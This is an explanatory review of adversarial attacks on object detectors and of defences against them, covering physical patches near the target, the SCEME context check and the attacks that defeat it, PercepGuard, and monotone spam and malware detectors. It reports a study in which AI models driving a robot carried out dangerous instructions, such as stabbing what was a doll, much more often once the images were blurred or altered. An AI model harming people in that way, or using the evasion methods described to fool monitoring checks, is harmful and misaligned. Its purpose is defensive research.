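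In the webcam test, the printed patch suppressed detections even of moving objects, as long as the patch stayed still. It had less effect on objects farther from it, and at the side of the scene it had to be larger to suppress distant detections. Lee and Kolter illustrated these results with frames and a video but gave no success rate, so the test shows that a printed patch can suppress detections on camera, but not how often it does.

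Simple geometry suggests why a webcam is a favourable setting. The patches in both studies were roughly a quarter as wide as the picture. For a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a patch that wide would measure about 14 centimetres at a distance of half a metre, and would fit on a sheet of office paper. It would have to be about 2.8 metres wide at 10 metres, and about 5.5 metres wide at 20. Lee and Kolter's well-made sign on the sidewalk would therefore have to be the size of a small billboard to fill the same share of the picture, unless the car came very close to it. Saha and colleagues suggested using a hacked roadside billboard, a wall or a bumper, but did not test any of these.

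A pattern can be smaller if it sits right next to its target. According to Saha and colleagues, the signboard in Huang, Kong and Lam's *Adversarial Signboard Against Object Detector* goes below a stop sign and makes the detector fail on that sign, and each stop sign needs its own signboard. The attacker does not touch the stop sign but loses the main advantage of the corner patch, which can hide every object of a category from one place.

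### Tests from the air

Aerial photography lets researchers directly compare patterns on a target with patterns beside it, because an attacker can put a printed sheet on a car's roof or on the ground around the car. The threat model in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) includes both options. Two earlier studies of aerial images had tested their patches only digitally. *CBA* (2023), short for "contextual background attack", still described physical attacks on aerial detection as somewhat scarce.

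In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) optimised patterns for three arrangements against a YOLOv3 detector they had adapted to overhead pictures of cars. One pattern covered much of the roof, another consisted of three strips around the car, and the third had two strips, one on each side. In digital images, the three strips worked best, lowering the detector's objectness scores by an average of 85.51%. With printed patterns and real cameras, the roof pattern worked best, cutting objectness to between 20% and 34% of its normal level.

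Woo and Lee attribute this reversal to the roof pattern being more consistently visible, which is plausible given the shapes they used. The roof sheet measured about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, while a strip was 3.2 metres long but only 20 centimetres wide. In an aerial image, a strip that narrow is only a few pixels wide, so a little blur can destroy its details. Total printed area does not explain the result, because three such strips cover almost twice as much ground as the roof sheet. They also assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, including its parameters. Simulating bad weather during the optimisation did not reliably help, although they had expected it to make the patterns more robust.

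In an earlier drone test, reported in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), researchers fixed a printed patch about 1.2 metres square to the roof of a Jeep and, in a separate trial, laid patches on the ground along its route. In digital images, such patches had produced false detections inside the patch and suppressed the detection of neighbouring objects. The researchers found no frame, at any height, in which the printed patches worked as intended. They had expected the patches to fail only above a certain height.

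The patch on the roof failed as much as those on the ground, so the failure is evidence more of the difficulty of printing any pattern for a drone than of a problem specific to patterns beside the target. Together with Woo and Lee's results, it also shows that digital success does not reliably predict success in the field. The arrangement with the best digital score was not the best in the field, and patches that worked digitally may not work there at all.

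### Driving systems and robots

Recent tests of driving systems and robots are more realistic, but most do not isolate the effect of something beside the target. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) attacked stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing the views from two lenses. They used simple repeating patterns instead of optimised pixels and traced the weakness to the way the cameras sample and calibrate their images. With the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, the attack made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving system. In a simulator, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 kilometres per hour.

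The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack that changes where the system locates an obstacle, not whether it finds one. An obstacle that seems 20 metres farther away than it is could be as dangerous as one that the detector misses. The attack uses black-and-white stripes and repeated patterns "in the environment", a phrase that could include the surface of the obstacle itself. The result is evidence that simple patterns can disturb a moving vehicle, but it gives only uncertain support to the narrower claim that a pattern can hide an object beside it.

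Robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements, may also be vulnerable. The Robot Report, a trade publication, describes an attack called VLAttack in which an adversarial patch within the camera's view reduced such a model's task success to zero. This does not necessarily mean the model overlooked an object, since a robot can also fail because the patch disrupts its movements directly.

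"Without touching the object" is too loose a description of contextual manipulation, because an object's image can be altered while the physical object stays the same. In a test called RoboSpoof, researchers changed only the camera images. According to Antipov (2026), in *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож*, they let five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, control a real two-armed robot and gave them dangerous instructions, such as stabbing an object that turned out to be a baby doll. With normal images, the models attempted the dangerous task in 81 of 300 trials. That number rose to 263 when the researchers blurred all the images, and to 291 when they replaced the dangerous objects on screen with harmless ones, such as an apple for the doll.

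Nobody touched the doll, but the model's input showed an apple, so the target had changed in the input. Blurring the whole picture also changes the target, so neither manipulation is evidence about context. The blurred trials do show what happens when evidence from the target becomes weak. Four of the models attempted the task in 97% to 100% of these trials, and Gemini 4 Argon in 45%. Most of the models followed the instruction when they could no longer identify the object, although they had often refused when they could.

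A sticker on the camera is another borderline case. In *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues put a translucent pattern on the lens, which lets an attacker with access to the camera hide several objects without going near them. Because the pattern lies between the camera and the scene, it can alter the pixels that show the target, so a detector that ignored everything outside the target's box could still be fooled.

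### Patterns worn on the target

Researchers have tested patterns on the target much more often than patterns beside it, and in more varied conditions. The camouflage clothing of Wang and colleagues is one of many designs for people who want to evade a camera. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers fixed a sheet of A4 paper to a pedestrian's chest and filmed it from an approaching car. The detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank, but failed completely when it carried the adversarial pattern. This comparison shows that the pattern caused the failure, not the paper covering part of the body. The researchers acknowledged that they could not strictly control the conditions on the road.

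In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a patch worn on the body against eight detectors, from YOLOv2 to the more recent YOLOv9. They set each detector's score on clean images at 100%. In digital images, patches designed for the detector being tested cut the score to 0.89% on YOLOv2, 6.95% on YOLOv9 and 28.40% on Faster R-CNN. Patches designed for a different detector still always cut the score to below 45%.

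Their measured tests with printed patches covered a much smaller range. Volunteers wore a 24 by 24 centimetre patch and stood 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres from the camera at three angles, with 20 trials for each combination. The attack succeeded most often at 1 to 1.5 metres and when the person faced the camera. Yan and colleagues describe 1.5 metres as far range for surveillance, but many surveillance cameras, and nearly all cars, have to detect people from much farther away.

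The most careful physical test covered longer distances and found weaker effects. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, used life-sized cardboard figures of celebrities and displayed the patches on a screen in front of them, so that they could change the pattern without changing the pose, position or lighting. They tested distances from 2 to 9 metres and a range of horizontal and vertical angles, always comparing the patches with a blank screen and random noise.

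The patches generally became less effective with distance, but the results were erratic, with sudden jumps that the researchers could not fully explain. The blank-screen controls mattered because the cardboard figures themselves became harder to detect from farther away, and some of that decline might otherwise have been mistaken for an effect of the patch. With real people, the patches succeeded only partly and failed in most cases that involved turning or moving to a different position.

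The same study shows how much an attacker depends on knowing the detector. Bagley and colleagues designed their patches for YOLOv2, and in digital images the better one lowered its average precision from 100% to 16.28%. The figure was 77.83% on the largest version of YOLOv5 and 71.11% on Faster R-CNN. They also tested printed patches in the physical set-up against detectors they had not designed them for, and found the results too poor to report.

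These difficulties are probably worse for a pattern beside the target. A patch on a pedestrian's chest grows and shrinks with the pedestrian as a car approaches, so it always covers about the same share of the body. The size of a sign on the sidewalk depends on its own distance from the camera, and the sign may leave the picture while the people it is meant to hide are still in view. The sign also has to influence the network's detection of people at a distance from it in the picture, and in the webcam test the pattern had less influence at a distance.

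The evidence that a printed pattern can hide a nearby object from a real camera is therefore thin. It consists mainly of a 2019 webcam demonstration without a success rate and a few aerial tests. In one aerial test, a pattern on the target worked better than one beside it, and in another, nothing worked. Digital tests leave little doubt that nearby patterns can fool some detectors, and the driving tests suggest that other kinds of patterns can mislead real vehicles. But none of these experiments placed a printed pattern beside a pedestrian on a road and measured how often a current detector missed the pedestrian over many approaches.

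## Can checking whether a scene makes sense expose an attack?

Context can also help expose an attack. If an object detector reports a speed limit sign beside a stop line and a zebra crossing, the label is suspicious, because a stop sign would be more likely there. In *Connecting the Dots*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) built what they believed was the first defence of object detectors to use this idea. A year later, a team that included Li defeated this defence by making the rest of the picture fit the false label.

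### How the check works

The defence, called SCEME, is an addition to Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions that might contain objects and then classifies each region. SCEME connects every region to all the others and to the scene as a whole, and learns four kinds of relation from ordinary photographs:

- Regions that cover the same object should have the same label.
- Certain objects tend to appear together, in typical relative positions and sizes.
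- Certain objects tend to appear against certain backgrounds.
- Objects should suit the scene as a whole.

For each region, SCEME produces a list of numbers called a context profile. Part of the profile describes the region's own visual features, and the rest describes how the network combined those features with information from the other regions and the whole scene.

An auto-encoder then checks the profile. This is a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and tries to reconstruct the original from them. It does this well only for inputs similar to those it was trained on. Li and colleagues trained a separate auto-encoder for each class of object, using profiles from unaltered pictures. If x is a region's profile, c is the label the detector gave it and AE_c is the auto-encoder for that label, SCEME raises an alarm when:

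error(x, AE_c(x)) > threshold

Suppose an attack makes the detector label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The stop sign's profile then goes to the auto-encoder for speed limit signs, which reconstructs it badly because it was not trained on such profiles. Another auto-encoder checks regions that the detector classifies as background, so SCEME can also look for hidden objects.

### How well it worked

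The ROC curve plots SCEME's recall against its false positive rate at every alarm threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen altered region has a larger error than a randomly chosen clean one. The area is 1 for a perfect check and 0.5 for guessing.

SCEME scored above 0.95 in 9 of 12 tests. The tests covered two photo collections, two kinds of alteration and three goals (mislabelling, hiding and inventing objects). Its lowest score, 0.869, was for invented objects. An earlier method, which smooths the picture and reduces its colours to see whether the predictions change, scored between 0.54 and 0.78.

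A detector with a large area under the curve can still raise many false alarms. In a test with 1,000 altered stop signs, SCEME caught 54% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, 74% at 1% and 93% at 10%. These rates are per region, and a picture contains many regions. If each picture had 30 regions and errors were independent, a false positive rate of 1% per region would produce a false alarm in about 26% of clean pictures.

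It is also unclear how much of SCEME's success came from context. A version that used only each region's own features still scored between 0.81 and 0.98. A simpler check based on which objects usually appear together scored only 0.55 to 0.81 on mislabelled objects. This suggests SCEME often detected a mismatch between the label and the object's own appearance rather than an odd combination of objects. But the experiment can't fully separate the two, because a region's features in Faster R-CNN already contain some information from the rest of the picture.

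The tests also assumed that the attacker would alter only one object or region and would not try to evade SCEME.

### A boat at a stop sign

*Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (Cai, Rane and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of an attacker changing a neighbouring label too. The example uses a simple co-occurrence check, which raises an alarm if the detector reports two kinds of object that never appear together in the training photographs. The picture shows a person, a crosswalk and a stop sign, and the attacker wants the detector to label the crosswalk as a boat.

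| Labels the detector reports | Pair never seen together | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Person, crosswalk, stop sign | None | no |
| Person, boat, stop sign | Boat and stop sign | yes |
| Person, boat, water | None | no |

Changing only the crosswalk triggers the check, but the same false label passes if the attack also changes the stop sign to water. This attack alters the target's own pixels, unlike the corner patch. Its contextual part is the change to the stop sign, which misleads the check.

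Cai and his co-authors designed the attack to work at the first attempt, without feedback from the target system. They estimated in advance how often they could make a detector mistake each kind of object for each other kind, then chose labels for the neighbouring objects that were easy to produce and that co-occurred with the false label. They tested the attack on 500 photographs, changing each colour value by at most 30 on a scale of 0 to 255. When they had a copy of the detector, 93% of the attacks produced the false label and passed the check, compared with 35% when they chose the neighbouring labels without regard to context. Against three detectors they had no copy of, 49% to 57% of attacks succeeded with context and 27% to 31% without it. Success against detectors they had no copy of was lower, at 35% to 49%, when they designed the attack on a different model.

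They assumed that the attacker and the defender used the same co-occurrence table. This assumption may be easy to meet, because Cai, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*, found an average correlation of 0.90 between the tables from PASCAL VOC and COCO. An attacker can learn from public photographs which objects tend to appear together.

The defender can't easily make the rule stricter, because unusual scenes occur. A real boat on a trailer at a stop sign would set off the alarm. Adding such photographs to the training data would prevent that false alarm, but would also let an attacker put a false boat beside a stop sign.

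### Helper objects

The transfer attacks of Cai and colleagues use a co-occurrence graph. Each node is a kind of object, and the link from one node to another gives the probability that a picture containing the first object also contains the second. Similar graphs record typical distances and sizes. To make a detector label a bird as a table, for example, the attack also makes it label another bird as a chair and report a nearby chair that doesn't exist. The attack adds these "helper objects" one at a time, checking after each step whether the detector makes the intended mistake.

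The detectors in this study had no separate consistency check, so the results show how helpers affect detection itself. Altering only the target succeeded 28.9% of the time on PASCAL VOC, with colour changes of up to 20, averaged over six detectors the attackers had no copy of. Adding helpers with random labels raised this to 40.3%, and using helpers that suited the false label raised it to 45.7%. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from making more changes and more attempts, and the other third came from making the scene coherent.

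### Optimising against the check itself

A co-occurrence table is much simpler than SCEME, which also uses visual features. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ADC*, attacked SCEME directly, in three steps:

1. They adjusted the picture's pixels until the detector gave the labels they wanted.
2. They looked for slightly different context profiles that the auto-encoders could reconstruct well.
3. They adjusted the pixels again so that the picture produced both the false labels and the new profiles.

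The researchers changed each colour value by at most 10 and set SCEME's threshold so that it raised a false alarm on 10% of unaltered pictures. An attack succeeded only if it fooled the detector and passed SCEME's check. For mislabelling on PASCAL VOC, 88.63% of the attacks fooled the detector and 90.51% of those passed the check, for an overall success rate of 80%. The table gives this overall rate for each attack goal, alongside the rate for an ordinary attack that ignored the check.

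| Goal | Photographs | Ordinary attack | ADC, whole picture altered | ADC, only the target area altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabel an object | PASCAL VOC | 19% | 80% | 59% |
| Hide an object | PASCAL VOC | 30% | 86% | 79% |
| Invent an object | PASCAL VOC | 39% | 66% | 33% |
| Mislabel an object | COCO | 11% | 73% | 59% |
| Hide an object | COCO | 11% | 69% | 74% |
| Invent an object | COCO | 15% | 57% | 39% |

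In one picture, ADC made the detector label a car as a television and part of the car park as a table. Nobody had specified the table; the optimisation added it because it made the profiles look more normal. ADC tended to succeed less often in pictures with more objects, perhaps because more things had to fit together.

Keeping the defender's model secret gave little protection. Yin and colleagues trained their own copy of the system on different photographs and designed the attacks on that copy. Against the original, the success rate for mislabelling on PASCAL VOC was 81%, about the same as when the attackers had access to the model. The largest drop, for hiding objects on PASCAL VOC, was from 86% to 74%. But the attackers still knew the design of the check and had similar training data.

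### Why hiding needs no help from the scene

When the attack could alter the whole picture, hiding objects was the most successful goal on PASCAL VOC, but mislabelling them did slightly better on COCO. When it could alter only the target area, hiding was the easiest goal on both datasets. This restriction made mislabelling and inventing objects much harder, but it made hiding only a little harder on PASCAL VOC and no harder on COCO.

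Yin and her co-authors' explanation is that a missing object seldom contradicts the scene. Removing the table from under a television in a car park makes the television look odder, but a street with one fewer pedestrian is still an ordinary street. A check based only on pairs of labels can never detect a hiding attack that leaves the other labels unchanged, because if every pair on the original list is acceptable, every pair left after one item is removed is acceptable too.

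SCEME avoids this blind spot because it also examines regions classified as background. When ADC altered the whole picture, attacks that fooled the detector by hiding an object passed SCEME less often than those that mislabelled or invented one. Hiding still did well overall because it fooled the detector so often.

### Checking the layout

Considering the position and size of objects can also strengthen a check. *GLOW* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed how weak a co-occurrence check is without this information. The attack gave every object in a picture the same false label, which usually passes the check because many kinds of object appear in groups. On COCO images, when the attacker had a copy of the detector, this fooled both the detector and the co-occurrence check about 90% of the time.

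The GLOW attack searches for a real photograph whose objects are arranged like those in the picture under attack, and copies its labels. It passed the co-occurrence check in 85% to 89% of cases, but only 20% to 22% also passed a stricter test that compared the layout with real scenes. When the attacker had no copy of the detector, 2% to 4% passed both. Layout therefore seems much harder to fake than a list of labels. But the layout test was used only to score attacks, and it would be of little use as a defence if it also rejected many ordinary photographs.

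### Checking against the car's own speed

All these checks compare one part of a picture with another, and the attacker can alter both. *That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, adds information from other video frames. It addresses attacks that make a self-driving car mistake the car ahead for a pedestrian and brake suddenly on a highway. Its system, PercepGuard, tracks the box around each object from frame to frame, and a separate network classifies the object from the box's shape and movement. If that classification differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. Five frames, or about a sixth of a second of video, are enough.

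On real driving footage, this basic version had a false positive rate of 5% and caught over 99% of attacks by people who didn't know about it. Against adaptive attackers, who knew how it worked and tried to evade it, the detection rate fell to 86% for the largest patches. These attackers could change the box from wide to tall, like a pedestrian's. The box's movement didn't reveal the attack, because a car ahead travelling at the same speed stays in about the same place in the picture, as a pedestrian does in front of a stationary car.

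The car's speed distinguishes the two cases, because a pedestrian can't walk at 60 kilometres per hour. Man and colleagues therefore gave PercepGuard the car's speed and the object's speed relative to the car, which a laser scanner (lidar) can measure. They then tested PercepGuard in a driving simulator against adaptive attackers who controlled different sensors.

| Sensors the attacker controls | Attacks detected | Attacks that succeed undetected |
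|---|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Camera and lidar | 97.9% | 1.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.3% | 13.3% |
| Camera, speed sensor and lidar | 72.7% | 24.8% |

The study's headline figures of 99% detection and a 5% false positive rate come from different data. The 99% comes from a simulator, where the false positive rate was about 8%, and the 5% comes from real footage. The rise in detection from 86% to 99% also compares real footage with simulation, so the extra data may not account for all of it. The table is better evidence because its rows differ only in what the attacker controls.

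This suggests that a consistency check is most useful when the attacker can't control what the target is checked against. Someone who can alter a picture can also alter the objects around the target, but Man and colleagues note that tampering with a speed sensor requires getting within a few centimetres of it. Similarly, AI monitors can compare an agent's account of its work with records the agent can't edit.

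The second source must add information as well as be independent. Giving the attacker control of the lidar made little difference, probably because the camera already shows relative speed by how the bounding boxes grow or shrink. The car's own speed is harder to work out from those boxes.

In road tests, Man and his co-authors mounted a 40-inch screen on the back of a truck or projected images onto the vehicle ahead. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks, or 96%. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 85%. Both misses involved pictures of people shown while the vehicles were moving at 2 miles per hour, a normal speed for a pedestrian. Sunlight overwhelmed the screen and projector, so the tests took place in a parking garage and, at night, on a campus street. They provide little evidence about how well PercepGuard would work on highways in daylight.

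PercepGuard can't detect hidden objects, because an object that the detector misses has no box to follow. If a corner patch made a pedestrian disappear, this check would raise no alarm. Man and colleagues suggest using lidar to find obstacles that the camera has missed, which would again depend on a sensor the attacker doesn't control.

### Newer checks

SCEME and the attacks on it are now mainly of historical interest, although *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) still describes ADC and the zero-query attack as ways to evade context checks. Many recent defences use vision-language models, and some look for traces of tampering without checking whether the scene is plausible.

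*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) examines the internal features of CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text. Its method caught 99.97% of successful attacks of one standard type and raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 normal images. The best earlier method tested caught 95.56% and raised 89. If one image in 10,000 were an attack, false alarms would outnumber real ones by nearly three to one, even with only 27 false alarms per 100,000 normal images. The 99.97% also doesn't measure how well the method would work against someone who optimised against it, as Yin and colleagues did against SCEME.

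*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents a detector that measures how well a picture matches many general prompts and how stable those matches are when the picture changes slightly. The detector remained fairly effective against kinds of attack absent from its training data. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested it against attackers who knew about it.

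Other checks compare the outputs of two models. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares an object detector's boxes with the outlines from a segmentation model, which marks the pixels of each object. The consistency score is the share of detections on which the two models agree, so an attack that fools only the detector lowers the score. But both models process the same picture, and an attacker might be able to fool them in the same way. *CrACK* (2026) describes attacks on the consistency between vision models that work together.

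A vision-language model could also provide a second opinion on what is in the scene. *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (2025) found that such models withstood unfamiliar attacks on driving systems much better than conventional networks did, even without special training. However, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls their robustness to physical patches a major concern.

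Checking whether a scene makes sense can also miss attacks that hide an object. *Do Not Leave a Gap* (2026) presents an attack meant to stop a vision-language model from detecting or describing one chosen object while preserving the rest of the scene. When such an attack works, the model's description leaves out the object but can still be plausible. The experiments used LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which are much older than the best current models.

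## Can a detector be built that added content cannot silence?

A consistency check is meant to recognise context that an attacker has manipulated. Another approach is to build a detector that keeps flagging its target whatever the attacker adds. Researchers have built such detectors for spam and malware, with some loss of accuracy. For images, they have proved a guarantee that covers only some objects.

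### Good-word attacks

By 2005, spammers had learned to surround their advertisements with words typical of ordinary email. This is an additive attack, which evades a detector only by adding content, with nothing removed or altered. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many such words a spammer would need. They trained two filters on about half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One was a naive Bayes filter, then the most popular kind, which gives each message a score:

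score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The filter adds up a log-odds score for each word in the message. Words that are more common in spam raise the total, words that are more common in legitimate email lower it, and the filter blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. A careful reasoner would also add log odds, but would not treat every word as independent evidence. Because the filter does, a spammer can outweigh even strong evidence of spam by adding enough words that are common in legitimate email.

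Lowd and Meek scaled the weights so that the median blocked message was one point above the threshold. Adding words whose weights totaled −1 would therefore get half of the blocked spam through. Random dictionary words backfired because spammers already used them so often that they had become a sign of spam. Common English words worked, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them. Words that were much more frequent in ordinary writing than in spam worked best, with 112 enough for the naive Bayes filter and 149 for the maximum entropy filter. These figures are estimates based on the average weight of the words on each list.

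Attackers who could send test messages to the filter needed only about 30 words. They first wrote a message that the filter barely classified as spam, then added dictionary words to it one at a time. Any word that changed the classification to legitimate was a good word.

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than the naive Bayes filter but not clearly safer. At the same false positive rate, it missed 31% less spam. However, its strongest sign of legitimate email had a weight of −0.63, almost two thirds of what was needed to get the median spam message past the filter, while the strongest sign in the naive Bayes filter had a weight of −0.13.

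*A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) reports that adding good words has remained the main focus of research on evading spam filters. The same method also works on other detectors, and *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) lists several examples. Liang and colleagues evaded the phishing filter then built into the Chrome browser by adding features typical of harmless pages. Šrndić and Laskov inserted content into malicious PDF files, which lowered their scores on the detector PDFrate from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%. Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones. Adding content suits malware authors because it leaves the harmful code intact, whereas removing something might stop the program from working.

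### Sum, mean and maximum pooling

These attacks succeed because of how the detectors pool evidence. A detector can pool feature scores by taking their sum, mean or maximum. Suppose a file has two malicious features, which score +3 and +2. The detector adds a fixed offset of −1 to the pooled score and raises an alarm if the result is above zero. With sum pooling, the result is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. If the attacker adds five harmless features that score −1 each, the result falls to −1 and the detector raises no alarm. With maximum pooling, only the highest feature score counts, so the result is 3 − 1 = 2 with or without the harmless features.

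| Pooling | Original file | With five features at −1 | With five features at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | −1 | 4 |
| Mean | 1.5 | −1 | −0.3 |
| Maximum | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last column shows an additional weakness of mean pooling. Adding five features that are no evidence either way still brings the result below zero, because the malicious features become a smaller share of the file. An attacker can achieve this dilution with meaningless padding.

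Maximum pooling has a drawback too, because weak signs no longer add up. Three features at +0.8 each would raise an alarm with sum pooling (2.4 − 1 = 1.4) but not with maximum pooling (0.8 − 1 = −0.2).

Many malware detectors use sum pooling without describing it that way. They represent a program as a long list of ones and zeros, with a one for each known feature the program contains. Herzog and colleagues point out that the first layer of a neural network then adds up one column of weights for each feature present, which is a sum over the set of features.

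Replacing the sum with a maximum is not enough if later layers still let signs of harmlessness lower the score. Suppose a network takes its maximum value for malice, 3, and subtracts its maximum value for harmlessness, 0, and then a further 1, giving a score of 2. Adding code with a harmlessness value of 4 lowers the score to −2, even though the malice value is still 3. Herzog and colleagues observed this in a real detector with maximum pooling. Their strongest attack could not weaken any sign of malice, but it strengthened the signs of harmlessness and evaded the detector in 96.5% of cases.

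### Monotone detectors

A detector is monotone if its danger score can never fall when content is added. For any set of features S and any added set A:

score(S ∪ A) ≥ score(S)

If a detector is monotone, meaning that added content never lowers its score, no additive attack can stop an alarm, because a score that starts above the threshold stays above it. According to Herzog and colleagues, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz showed in 2025 that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier applied to some suitable set of internal features. Complete protection against additions therefore requires monotonicity in some form. A robust detector's original score may still fall after an addition, for example from 4 to 3, as long as it stays above the threshold so that the alarm remains.

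The simplest way to build such a detector is to forbid negative weights. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues did this in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) by resetting to zero any weight that became negative during training. The detector's score starts at a negative offset, which means "harmless", and each feature can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. Features typical of harmless files help to set the offset during training but have no influence afterwards.

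Tests of the idea covered two malware detectors, trained on two million Windows files, and spam filters for two collections of email. One malware detector, MalConv, is a neural network that processes the raw bytes of a file, and the other checks which short byte sequences the file contains. The attackers knew every weight and could add whatever they liked.

| Detector | Recall, ordinary | Recall, non-negative | Attacks that worked, ordinary | Attacks that worked, non-negative |
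|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 97.2% | 88.8% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| Byte sequences | 98.7% | 88.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam filter, 2006 email | 99.3% | 82.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam filter, 2007 email | 99.9% | 94.0% | 100% | 0% |

To evade the ordinary versions, the attackers had to add only seven words to the 2006 email, four to the 2007 email and 41 byte sequences to the malware. The non-negative versions stopped nearly all of these attacks but missed more spam and malware when nobody was attacking. By these figures, the non-negative byte-sequence detector catches more malware overall once about 10% of malicious files use the attack, because the ordinary detector's catch rate then falls from 98.7% to about 88.8% (98.7% × 0.9). For the 2006 email, the constraint also raised the share of blocked messages that were legitimate from about 3% to 9%.

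The 0.6% of attacks that still worked on MalConv show how such a guarantee can fail in practice. MalConv accepts inputs of a fixed length, about 2.1 million bytes, and fills out shorter files with a padding symbol. Malicious files in the training data were shorter on average, so the network had learned to treat padding as a slight sign of malice. When attackers appended a section to a small file, the new bytes replaced some of the padding, which removed some of that sign and lowered the score. Random bytes worked as well as optimised ones. The same problem could arise in any system with a fixed input length if new content displaces something else.

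In 2018, Incer and colleagues tried a different monotone design, made of decision trees, for Windows programs. They reported that the detection rate fell by about 13%. It fell because a monotone detector cannot treat any feature as a sign of innocence. If a harmless program contains every feature of a malicious one plus some others, the detector must give the harmless program at least as high a score, so it can catch the malicious program only by raising a false alarm on the harmless one.

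### MalSets

Herzog and colleagues tried to reduce this cost with MalSets, a monotone detector for Android apps. It starts from a list of an app's features, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. Older detectors usually keep only 10,000 features chosen during training and discard the rest. In the researchers' data, 85% of the distinct features in the test period had never appeared in the training year. MalSets can use all of them, in four steps:

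1. A general text encoder converts the name of each feature into a list of 3,072 numbers.
2. A small neural network converts each of these lists into 200 values, none of them negative.
3. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps the highest value found among all the app's features.
4. A final layer multiplies these 200 maxima by weights that cannot be negative, adds them up and adds a fixed offset.

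In symbols, where φ_j(s) is the value of feature s in position j:

score(S) = b + Σ_j w_j · max_{s ∈ S} φ_j(s), with every w_j ≥ 0

Steps 1 and 2 process each feature separately, so added code cannot change the values of the malicious features. It can only raise the maxima in step 3, and a higher maximum cannot lower the score in step 4. Because there are 200 positions instead of one, different kinds of evidence can still add up. The small network in step 2 can have negative weights, which gives MalSets more freedom than a network whose weights must all be non-negative.

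The researchers used 224,965 apps from the Google Play store, about a tenth of them malicious. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, adjusted it during the first half of 2022 and measured its performance over the next 30 months, up to December 2024. Every month, they added 400 correctly labeled apps to each detector's training data, usually the ones that detector had classified with the least confidence.

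The attackers had a stock of 33,280 pieces of code from harmless apps and could add up to 100 pieces to each malicious one. Herzog and colleagues compared five ways of choosing them:

- picking pieces at random
- picking at random from pieces that change the features the detector uses
- trying random pieces and keeping those that lower the score
- searching more systematically with the help of the detector's responses
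- calculating from the detector's own weights which piece lowers the score most

These attacks succeeded in 61% to 96% of cases, averaged over the detectors that were not monotone. None succeeded against MalSets or the other monotone detectors. That follows from the mathematics, so the accuracy these detectors retained is more informative. The researchers measured it with F1, a score that is high only when both recall and precision are high. When the two are equal, F1 has the same value.

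| Type of detector | F1 without the monotone constraint | F1 with it | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 6.9 |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 14.2 |
| Neural network with sum pooling | 37.5 | 13.1 | 24.4 |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 38.4 | 9.7 |

MalSets scored 14.5 points higher than the best earlier monotone design and higher than 10 of the 12 published detectors in the comparison, most of which had no protection. But adding protection still lowered its score. It lost more points than the linear detector did, and its relative loss of 20% was only slightly smaller than the linear detector's 23%. Its advantage comes mainly from starting with a much better design. All the scores are low because it is hard to recognise malware that appears months or years after the training data.

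The larger set of features explains part of the improvement. With the usual 10,000 features, 32% of malicious apps had a harmless counterpart with all the same visible features and more. With all features, this was true of only 3%. However, a version of MalSets limited to 100,000 features reached about the same F1, so much of the benefit seems to come from having many features rather than an unlimited number. Maximum pooling helped less than the simple example might suggest. Replacing it with a sum lowered F1 by only 2.1 points and left the detector just as secure, because a sum of non-negative values is also monotone.

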